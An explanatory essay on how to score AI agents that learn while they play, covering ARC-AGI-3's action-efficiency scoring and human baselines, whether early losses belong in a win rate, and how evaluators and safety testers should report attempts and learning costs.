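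These results show that Opus 5 is far from the best human play, but not how it compares with an ordinary player, who might well need more than 44 minutes the first time.

Fujinuma and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to how people set records. An agent edits a complete list of button presses, replays it and sees how long it took. It repeats this over 200 turns, and only its fastest version counts. Starting from Opus 5's run, the model Kimi K3 cut the time to the first badge by 24.4%, mostly by avoiding one of the two knockouts. The new time was still about three times the record. The model GLM 5.2 came close to the world record on the first level of Super Mario Land, where it could test many versions per turn.

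The number of attempts mattered more than the choice of model in these experiments. An agent that edits button presses frame by frame doesn't need quick reactions, while the human record-holders played in real time. A fairer comparison would be with tool-assisted speedruns, in which people also edit the inputs one frame at a time. GPT-5.6-sol cut three frames from a 2003 tool-assisted run of Super Mario Brothers that was 18,834 frames long. Speedrunners had already replaced that run with better ones.

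### A benchmark that charges for exploration

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), compares agents' first attempts with humans' first attempts and counts every action. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

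For each level, the score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

An agent that uses as many actions as the baseline on a level gets 100%. Taking twice as many actions gives 25%, and taking ten times as many gives 1%. The score for each level is capped at 115% so that a lucky shortcut on one level can't make up for poor play on many others. An agent reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. The formula in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give 115%.

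The game score is an average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 11% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 32 | 115% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 100% |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is

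(1 × 0.11 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 1.15 + 5 × 1) / 15 = 88%

This agent wasted many actions at the start but lost only 12 points. If it had earned the same five level scores in reverse order, its game score would have been 52%. ARC-AGI-3 therefore counts early mistakes but gives them less weight. According to the paper, this is because early levels are easy and an agent can sometimes finish them by chance.

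An agent gets no credit for levels it leaves unfinished, so its score for a game can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. An agent that finishes four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all games.

If the agent runs out of lives, it has to restart the level, and its actions from the failed attempt still count toward the total. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026), the restart itself counts as one more action. An agent can't return to a level it has completed, so it can't replay an early level more efficiently once it understands the game.

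To save money, the ARC Prize Foundation also stops an agent that uses five times the human number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since such a level would be worth less than 4% anyway. That is true of the level itself, but the stopped agent also scores nothing on every later level. Suppose the agent in the table had needed 120 actions on level 2, six times the baseline, and then played the other levels as shown. Its game score would be 85% without the limit but 0.7% with it, because only its 11% on level 1 would count.

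### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the foundation's tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco. The paper gives a count of 486 participants, which covers all 414 games under consideration. Participants received the same general prompt as the models, saw each game once and had one attempt at it. A session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for each game solved.

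The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one, usually out of about ten who tried. Most attempts failed. In the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

An average participant would therefore score well below 100%. In sp80, a six-level game, two of 12 people finished, and most of the others stopped at level 4 or earlier. Even if all 12 had been perfectly efficient on the levels they completed, their average score could not have exceeded 35%.

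The baseline also leaves out people who didn't finish the level. The foundation ranks those who did by their number of actions and takes the middle person, or the slower of the middle two if an even number finished. So the "median human" on a difficult level is the median of the few who finished it. The best human records in Li and colleagues' study are also selected for success, though much more strongly.

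An earlier version of the scoring used the second-best person instead of the median. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 80 actions. An agent that needs 50 would score 25% against the second-best person and 64% against the median. ARC Prize switched to the median after finding a level where an early choice, made without enough information, could rule out the shortest solution, so the second-best result reflected luck as well as skill.

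At the same time, the foundation raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level scored below 100% overall, even after easily beating it on all the others. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. But AI scores were then so low that the baseline hardly mattered, because an agent that doesn't finish a level gets zero whichever person it is compared with.

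The human baseline might also have been harder if participants had been paid for saving actions. They earned money for solving games, but nothing extra for using few actions. They were short of time and pressing a key is quick, so trying things out was often more sensible than thinking carefully, though some did restart levels to improve their efficiency.

### Is the squared penalty too harsh?

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls the squared term a "Quadratic Exploration Penalty" because it sharply reduces an agent's score for actions taken just to learn the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* argues for the squared term on the grounds that a simple ratio would be too generous. A ratio would give half credit to an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person, and so would not separate nearly human play from clearly worse play.

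Squaring the ratio of human actions to agent actions affects rankings. Suppose one agent finishes every level with twice as many actions as people take, and another matches people on levels that carry half the weight but never finishes the rest. Both score 50% with the simple ratio, but squaring it lowers the first agent's score to 25% and leaves the second's at 50%. Someone who needs the games finished would prefer the first agent, while someone who wants evidence of quick understanding might prefer the second.

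The square also makes low scores hard to interpret. An agent could score 4% by finishing every level with five times as many actions as a human, the maximum allowed, or by playing perfectly in one game out of 25. A reader would need the number of completed levels as well as the score to tell these very different abilities apart.

There is a good argument for a heavy penalty, though, because without one an agent could succeed by trying everything. In a 2025 preview competition with three hidden games, the winning program used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen. It explored as much as it could to come across a solution, and scored 12.58%. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this kind of search as a poor substitute for working out the rules, and scores it accordingly.

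### From under 1% to 99.9%

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. The squared penalty only partly explains these low scores. Any level finished within the action limit earns at least about 4%, so Opus 4.6 can't have completed more than about an eighth of the levels, counted by weight.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, only the notes a model writes carry over from one move to the next. The adapted harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

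Each figure is the best score from six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The setting hardly matters on the adapted harness, where the six scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. On the standard harness, Astra's score depends heavily on the setting, ranging from 17.5% to 62.7%.

In the adapted harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after agents could finish the games. If that pattern is general, differences between today's best models come mainly from which levels they finish, and the argument about squaring matters less than it did.

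A score of 100% means that the agent finished every level and was, overall, at least as efficient as the median successful person. The score measures first attempts, but a model has already been trained before it makes one. The 25 public games have been available since March, and a developer could generate thousands of similar ones for training. To limit this advantage, the foundation tests agents on private games with different mechanics and reports only general-purpose systems on its official leaderboard. People also bring a lifetime of experience to the games, so neither side's score accounts for all its preparation.

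### What the action count leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 does not penalize reasoning, because it counts only inputs that change the game as actions. An agent may think for an hour before pressing a key. It may also work out the rules, build a simulation of the game and lose there a thousand times without those losses affecting its score.

Astra did something like this in another harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path through the maze. It then added the rules for fighting and a model of how the guards move, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize warns that these results reflect the model and its tools together, since human participants could not run code and did not even have a notepad.

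*ARC-AGI-3* measures efficiency by counting actions because they are the easiest quantity to compare between people and machines. A count of a model's tokens would have no human equivalent, because nobody can count a person's thoughts. The paper acknowledges that efficiency could also mean using less time, computing power or data, or taking fewer risks.

Counting actions makes sense where mistakes do real damage and computing is cheap. A robot that breaks glassware while it learns, for example, should plan more and try less. Action counts are less useful to someone who pays for the computing. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, compared with about $13 per game for human participants, before bonuses.

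On the standard harness, Astra's run with the most reasoning cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%, while its run with no extra reasoning cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%. The run with more reasoning probably cost less because an agent that understands the game needs fewer turns, and each turn costs money. Actions and cost can therefore fall together, but a reader has to check both. The foundation's leaderboard helps by plotting score against cost.

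*ARC-AGI-3* also separates the actions needed to learn a game from those needed to carry out a solution. For each game, it estimates the fewest actions a player who already knew the rules would need, and compares this with the best first attempts. If a level takes 12 actions with full knowledge and 20 on a first attempt, the other 8 went on exploration and mistakes. Earlier sections measured this same quantity in lost games. The official score doesn't separate the two kinds of action, so an agent that explores efficiently but takes a roundabout route to the goal can have the same score as one that explores inefficiently but takes a direct route.

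### How decisions change with practice

ARC-AGI-3 records how many actions a first attempt takes, but not whether a player's decisions keep improving over many games. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) examines whether they do. The study collected 709 games from 32 people, including master's and doctoral students, who reported no recent experience with the game they were given. Each person played at least 11 games of Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, or CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat. Four kinds of self-improving language-model agents played the same games, though not against the people, in separate runs of 128 episodes.

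Each game has an obvious move that is often bad. In Othello, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later. Guo and colleagues call this the greedy move. They let a solver or another scoring program rate every legal move, and looked at positions where the greedy move was clearly worse than the best one:

greedy trap avoidance = trap positions where the player chose a better move than the greedy one / all trap positions

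A player who meets 20 such positions and chooses a better move than the greedy one in 12 of them scores 60%. The chosen move doesn't have to be the best one.

A second measure covers all positions and takes the size of the improvement into account. It turns the ratings V of the legal moves into shares P that add up to 1, and averages the difference between the player's move and the greedy move:

P(move) = exp(V(move)/τ) / sum of exp(V/τ) over all legal moves

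greedy value difference = average of [P(move played) − P(greedy move)]

The constant τ sets how strongly the shares favour the best moves. If τ is 1 and three moves have ratings of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A player who chooses the first move when the second is the greedy move scores 0.42 for that position.

Measures like these can reveal learning sooner than a win rate does. A game has only one result but many decisions, and a player can improve for some time before winning more often. However, the measures depend on the quality of the scoring program and on the assumption that learning means choosing the greedy move less often. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have learned something else.

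Most people improved. In Four in a Row, all 12 players chose the solver's best move more often as they gained experience. If each player were equally likely to improve or decline by chance, all 12 would improve in about one in 4,000 studies. All nine CircleCat players got better at cutting off the cat's escape routes. The evidence is weaker for one Othello measure. Seven of 11 players got better at keeping more moves available than their opponent, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good 27% of the time.

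The agents sometimes improved too, but their gains were noisy and often disappeared in later episodes. Guo and colleagues found that agents could write down a sensible principle, such as checking for threats, without applying it when choosing a move. In Four in a Row, some misjudged where a piece would land. If researchers had scored each agent at its peak, they would have credited it with skills it later lost.

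This finding covers only four learning methods and three games. Guo and colleagues also left out agents trained by reinforcement learning, which can become far stronger than these participants but usually need to play many more games.

### Performance and competence

An agent's early losses may show that it doesn't know how to play, or only that something prevents it from using what it knows. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes this distinction from linguistics and psychology. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Someone who knows the right form but accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a mistake in performance.

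When psychologists show babies an object that seems to float without support, the babies look at it for longer, as if surprised. Apparently they know that things fall, and they drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands. In other cases, a fairer test confirms a difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

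Firestone suggests making comparisons fairer by giving machines human limits, giving people the machines' limits, or adapting the task to each. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between performance and competence to language models.

In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the standard harness gave Astra a handicap that human participants didn't have. The lower score is a fair measure of how well Astra plays with only its own notes, but poor evidence that it couldn't work out the remaining games.

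The comparison is harder when a harness adds knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game tr87 by itself and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. On bp35, it scored 0% with and without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model could perceive the games well enough, and that the harness helped mainly where its designers' strategies fit the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* instead considers perception the main obstacle, ahead of planning. Testing the same harness on games its designers had never seen can help show whether it removed a handicap or supplied part of the solution.

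*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. The claim that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 can encourage this mistake if readers think it means a typical person finishes every game.

The 42% success rate in the public games probably understates what people could do. Half of the unsuccessful attempts that ended within the 20-minute limit lasted less than five minutes. Many participants evidently gave up early, perhaps because an easier game would earn them the same $5. With more time or a better reason to continue, some would probably have solved the games they abandoned.

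## What each score supports, and how to report it

A developer who reports an 80% win rate may mean that the agent now wins 80% of its games, or that anyone who repeats the training will get an agent that does. People often base three other claims on the same number. Each of the five needs different evidence, and early losses matter to only some of them.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What happens to early losses |
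|---|---|---|
| The agent plays this well now | Enough games with a frozen copy against named opponents | Left out |
| It can be trained to play this well | Final results of several complete training runs, including the failures | Left out, but failed runs count |
| It learns quickly | Learning curves from several runs, with the number of games on the horizontal axis | They form the start of each curve |
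| Using it while it learns costs this much | Every game from its first day in use, exploratory moves included | Counted in full |
| It will play this well against new opponents or in new games | Tests with opponents or games that nobody used to train or choose the agent | Left out, unless it has to learn again there |

A frozen test supports only the claim about current play, however many games it includes. In the pendulum task that Tanaka and Mahmood studied, about 30% of training runs failed, and nobody could find that out by testing one successful agent. Even five successes in five runs are weak evidence that the training works, because that result would still occur about one time in 20 if 45% of runs failed.

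For claims about new opponents, it helps to define a capability over a particular set of inputs. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes this approach, in which a model has a capability over that set if it reliably shows the capability there. For a game-playing agent, the set includes the opponents, the rules and the starting positions. A claim that extends beyond the tested set requires sampling from the larger set. Castro recommends tuning algorithms on one group of games and comparing them only on another. If the agent has to learn each new game from scratch, its win rate in an old game is little help, and the new game needs its own learning curve.

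### Scoring the policy or the whole lifetime

Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, define two scores for robots and other agents that learn without anyone resetting their surroundings. At each step, a learner produces an action, which may be exploratory, and its best guess at a good policy. Deployed evaluation scores the guesses, using separate test runs from which the agent learns nothing. Continuing evaluation scores the actions:

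deployed score = sum over training of (expected reward of the best policy − expected reward of the current guess)

continuing score = average reward per step as the run becomes endlessly long

A lower deployed score is better, and a higher continuing score is better. For a cleaning robot, deployed evaluation measures how well the robot could clean a messy home, while continuing evaluation measures how clean the home stays.

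Sharma and colleagues write that an algorithm can typically optimise for either continuing or deployed evaluation, but not both. Suppose a robot has to learn to close a door and earns a reward for every moment the door is shut. Under continuing evaluation, it has little reason to open the door, so it gets no practice at closing it. Deployed evaluation encourages the robot to reopen the door so that it can practise.

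The deployed score leaves out the rewards the agent earned in training, but it still penalises slow learning because it adds up the shortfall of every guess. In the worked example, that sum is the same 140 wins, if no policy can win more than 80% of games and the agent doesn't explore. The continuing score includes every early loss, but a shortfall of 140 wins doesn't change the average over an endless run.

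### The argument for leaving early losses out

The argument has three premises:

1. A claim about capability is about what the agent can do now.
2. A weaker policy played the early games.
3. Games played by a different policy are not evidence about the current one.

If all three conditions hold, early losses don't belong in the score. The person making the claim decides whether it is about the present. Researchers can test whether the early policy was weaker by saving a copy at the start and later playing it against the same opponents as the new one. If the old copy wins as often as the new one, the early losses came from bad luck or harder opponents, and leaving them out would be no better than starting the count after a losing streak.

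The last premise is a little too strong. Policies often change gradually, so yesterday's games are some evidence about today's policy, and they are especially useful if only ten games from today are available. But after 2,000 test games with a frozen copy, the old games add almost nothing.

### The argument for counting them

The opposing argument starts from a different subject:

1. The claim is about the learner, meaning the program together with its way of learning.
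2. The early games are part of what the learner does.
3. A score that leaves them out hides what the learning cost.

Early losses matter to anyone who will use the agent while it learns, but that isn't a reason to combine early and late games in one percentage. A cumulative win rate includes the early losses but doesn't show how many were due to learning, since a program that never learns can have the same rate. Reporting the final win rate alongside the number of extra games lost during learning shows both how well the agent ends up playing and how much it lost getting there.

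It also matters who bears the early losses. Someone who installs a finished chess program doesn't experience its training losses. If 1,000 people receive copies of the trained agent from the worked example, the wins lost to learning come to 0.14 per person, compared with 140 per person if each of them has to train an agent from the beginning.

### Three difficult learners

Suppose the agent in the worked example plays 2,000 games and then trains on a different game. When it returns to the first game, it has forgotten much of what it knew and wins only 400 of the next 1,000 games. Its cumulative win rate of 62% now overestimates its current play because it includes wins by a better policy that no longer exists. Leaving out games by earlier policies also leaves out these wins.

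The 80% rate still supports the claim that the agent can be trained to that level, and developers who saved a copy can restore it. Someone who depends on the agent during those last 1,000 games loses another 400 wins to forgetting, nearly three times the number lost to the original learning. A measure of lost wins that covers only the start of the agent's life would miss this.

If a fresh copy of an agent replaces the old one after each game, no copy ever plays with a stronger, later policy. There is then no reason to exclude any losses, even under the argument for leaving out early ones. In the worked example, the right win rate to report is about 10%. If each copy plays 100 games, the average is 25%, although a copy could have reached 80% with more time. A company that starts a new copy for every customer should therefore report the average win rate over a typical customer's games, including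 early losses.

The hardest case for a frozen test is an agent whose mistakes can't be undone. For example, a robot might learn table tennis along the curve of the worked example, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking beyond repair after each loss. It would lose about 339 of its first 1,000 games, so it would have a 29% chance of breaking in that time. A robot that starts at the final level would lose about 200 games and have an 18% chance. Tests of the surviving robots would show an 80% win rate in both cases. That is accurate for the survivors, but a buyer of an untrained robot also needs to know about the 29% chance that it breaks in its first 1,000 games.

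This problem is hard to see in most games because each new game resets the board. According to Sharma and colleagues, standard benchmarks reset an agent's surroundings every 100 to 1,000 steps, often after only seconds or minutes. A robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach has to wait for a person to put the object back. When Sharma and colleagues made resets rare, both standard algorithms and methods designed for infrequent resets struggled and often got stuck.

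### What it means to be able to win

Philosophers often say that someone is able to do something if they would succeed when they tried. We can apply this idea to a program if we have a test for trying that doesn't require a mind. A move can count as an attempt to win if it changes when something relevant changes, such as the position of an opponent's piece, but not when something irrelevant changes, such as the colour of the board.

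Random exploratory moves fail this test, so losses they cause are poor evidence that the agent can't win. This is a reason to switch off exploration when measuring ability, but some early losses still count. Once the tic-tac-toe program's table contains some estimates, its highest-rated moves do depend on the position, and a loss caused by those moves is a failure of the policy at that moment.

Luck can also make a weak agent look able, since a program that moves at random will sometimes win. An agent shows ability by winning reliably and for reasons connected with the game. The Brute reliably scored high on Atari by replaying a fixed sequence of moves, so researchers had to disturb the sequence to find out what it could do.

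Whether a language-model agent was a weaker player during its early losses depends on what counts as the agent. Suppose a model loses its first nine games and wins the tenth with the help of its notes. If the agent is the model alone, its weights never changed, and one could argue that it was able to win all along but lacked the right notes. If the agent includes the notes, it became able to win during the ten games, so it was a weaker player when it lost the early ones. Both descriptions are reasonable.

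Notes are limited evidence about the model because they may contain the answer. Testers can check for this by changing the situation, as Li and colleagues did with the menu in Poisoner.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* also distinguishes between claims that a capability is absent, partly present or robustly present. A few early losses can't establish that a capability is absent, just as a few wins can't establish that it is robust. The survey also describes a view that a model can add if some circuit inside it performs addition, even when that circuit isn't active. On this view, an agent could have a capability and still fail every test of it. This view is useful for simple functions that researchers can locate inside a network, but it would be hard to apply to a capability as complicated as winning at Stratego.

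### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The ARC benchmarks, which include ARC-AGI-3, grew out of a 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The definition accounts for the range of tasks, how much they differ from what the system has seen before, the knowledge it starts with and the experience it needs. A high final win rate is not enough to show intelligence under this definition, because developers can produce skill in one game through extensive practice or built-in knowledge of the game.

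On this definition, the early part of the learning curve is central evidence. But if experience is measured in games, two agents that reach the same level after the same number of games are equally efficient, even if one lost far more of them.

Starting knowledge makes comparisons harder. A language model trained on hundreds of chess books might learn a chess variant in 50 games, while a network with random weights might need 50,000. The language model learned faster in the ordinary sense, but it started with far more knowledge, and there is no agreed way to convert chess books into games played. The definition gives a good reason to publish the learning curve and describe what the agent knew beforehand, but it doesn't yet provide a simple number for ranking these two learners.

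Nor does inefficient learning make a skill less real. AlphaZero needed millions of training games to learn chess, but it still beat Stockfish.

### Why early failures reassure little in safety tests

A test for a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems, asks what someone could achieve with a model. People who want to misuse it can try many times and keep the one attempt that works. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the chance of success in a single attempt, from capability, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

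chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose one model always solves half of the tasks in a test and never solves the rest, while another has a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The first model is more accurate, at 50% against 30%. But if both get ten attempts at each task, the first still solves 50% of the tasks and the second solves about 97%.

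A long run of failures also rules out less than it may seem to. A model with success rate p fails K times in a row with probability (1 − p)^K. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives an upper limit on the success rate of p ≈ 3/K. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this rule with 128 attempts, for a limit of about 2.3%. A model with that success rate would still have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 further attempts.

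Both calculations assume that p stays fixed, but p changes as an agent learns. Suppose an agent fails 50 times while it works out how a system behaves, then succeeds half the time. The rule gives an upper limit of 6% per attempt from the 50 failures, or a 27% chance of at least one success in the next five attempts, when the real chance is 97%.

The number of attempts to allow depends on the threat. Early failures are more reassuring if each one would alert the victim or use up something expensive, because the attacker may not get to the later attempts. They are not very reassuring if the attacker can practise unnoticed on a copy of the target.

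Epoch AI pointed out in July 2026 that learning after release would make dangerous capabilities harder to detect in advance, because a model could pass a safety test and later acquire the skill it had lacked. This was before practice began to help agents in Epoch AI's board-game test. A gain in a board game is very different from a dangerous skill, but it is a reason for safety testers to give a model practice before the scored attempts and to report how much it had.

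### What evaluators' guidance recommends

In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, recommends testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. Its methods include better prompts, external tools, and choosing the best of several answers. The institute cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would. It also considers who might use the model, since attackers differ in skill and computing power.

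Choosing the best of several answers inflates a score if the claim is about a single attempt, but it is part of the method being tested when the question is what a determined person could achieve.

Government institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, have published joint advice for outside evaluators. Their paper, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), recommends that evaluators decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure before they begin. Tests of agents are outside its main scope, but it says many of its practices also apply to them.

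To find the upper limit of a model's ability, evaluators may change the prompts over successive runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Here the evaluators, rather than the model, learn from the early failures, and the record preserves those failures even though the final score excludes them. The same rule would work well for an agent that practises by itself. For claims about typical use, the guidance says that measured performance should match what the model would do in practice, so a score reached after forty rounds of prompt changes would be misleading if ordinary users write one prompt.

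The US standards agency NIST also invited comments, until 31 March 2026, on its draft advice about benchmark tests of language models (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Researchers at Princeton University replied in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They say the draft recognises that high-stakes assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour, and that it treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated attempts to be a basic requirement, and use five per task themselves.

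Repeating a game under identical conditions tests whether an agent behaves consistently. An agent that keeps its notes doesn't start its second attempt under the same conditions, because it has learned from the first. To measure a learning agent's consistency, evaluators would have to erase its memory and repeat the whole series of games.

### Counting failures in use

Anyone who claims that an agent is reliable has to count its failures in use. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference between losing capability and losing reliability with a hypothetical model that tries ten tasks four times each. At first, the model solves nine tasks every time and never solves the tenth. In one variation, it solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four, so it has lost the ability to do three tasks but is as consistent as before. In another,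 it still solves nine tasks at least once, but none of them all four times.

Both variations could produce 24 successes in 40 attempts, a 60% success rate. The first model is useful to someone who knows which six tasks to give it. The Princeton University researchers likewise argue that developers can plan around a real agent's failures if it fails on the same tasks every time, but not if it fails on different tasks in each run.

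In the Princeton study of 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved only marginally. Reliability may have improved more in newer models, but better average performance alone wouldn't show it. The researchers also want evaluators to report how serious the failures are. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough if a person checks its work but inadequate if it acts alone, particularly if an error could delete a company's database.

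A learning agent's early failures count only if they happen after someone starts relying on it. Losses during its first week of use make it less reliable for its users, even if it plays perfectly in the second week, but losses in a simulator before release don't.

### A form for reporting the score

No single number can support all five claims, but a short form can include the evidence for several of them. The form below is filled in for the worked example, with expected results rather than real ones. The agent plays 2,000 training games, and its developers then test a frozen copy in another 2,000 games.

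| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Final win rate | 80%, from 1,600 wins in 2,000 test games; 95% interval from 78.2% to 81.8% |
| Learning cost | 139 wins missed in the first 1,000 training games; 95% interval from about 110 to 170 |
| Number of games | 2,000 training games in one run, then 2,000 test games |
| Opponents | One fixed program, the same in training and testing |
| Exploration | No random moves in training or testing |
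| Selection rule | The last checkpoint, as decided before training; no other runs |
| What the agent was told would count | Reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, in every game |
| Full curve | Wins in each of the first ten blocks of 100 games: 25, 47, 60, 68, 73, 75, 77, 78, 79, 79; about 80 per block after that |

The interval for the final win rate is the test result plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and it accounts only for luck in the test games. A result from one training run supports a claim about how well this agent plays against this opponent. The developers would need results from other runs to claim that the training works in general, and tests against other opponents to claim that the agent can beat them.

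The learning cost is much less certain than the final win rate. It is the difference between the 800 wins expected at the final rate and the 661 actual wins, and luck affects both numbers. Counting all 2,000 training games would add only about one win to the estimate but widen the interval to about 90 to 190, because the agent hardly learns in the second thousand games while luck still affects their results a lot. Developers should use a pilot run to choose how many games to count, or fix the number in advance.

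Researchers should also justify the number of games they use. Castro recommends explaining how an experiment's length relates to the question under study. For example, BBF is an agent for the two-hour Atari test, but its developers also trained it for longer to check that it would keep improving.

An agent's instructions can change how it plays early games, as they did when Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through unscored playthroughs. Reports should also record small changes in wording. In August 2026, Epoch AI revised its prompt to state more clearly that agents have to discover the 21 objectives themselves, so agents scored before and after the change received slightly different instructions.

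Castro notes that most reinforcement learning agents learn from discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive, while researchers score them on the undiscounted total. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a win 500 steps away is worth less than 1% of an immediate one. An agent may then learn to prefer a small early reward to a larger late one, which lowers its score. Castro therefore recommends reporting the discount factors used for training and for evaluation.

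For a language-model agent, the form needs two more lines, one for the harness and one for the notes the agent has when the test begins. It should also show where practice ended, which can be unclear when several copies of a model play at once. In a newer version of Epoch AI's board-game test, a lead agent can send up to four others to play, so the software locks the scored playthroughs until all the practice ones are finished.
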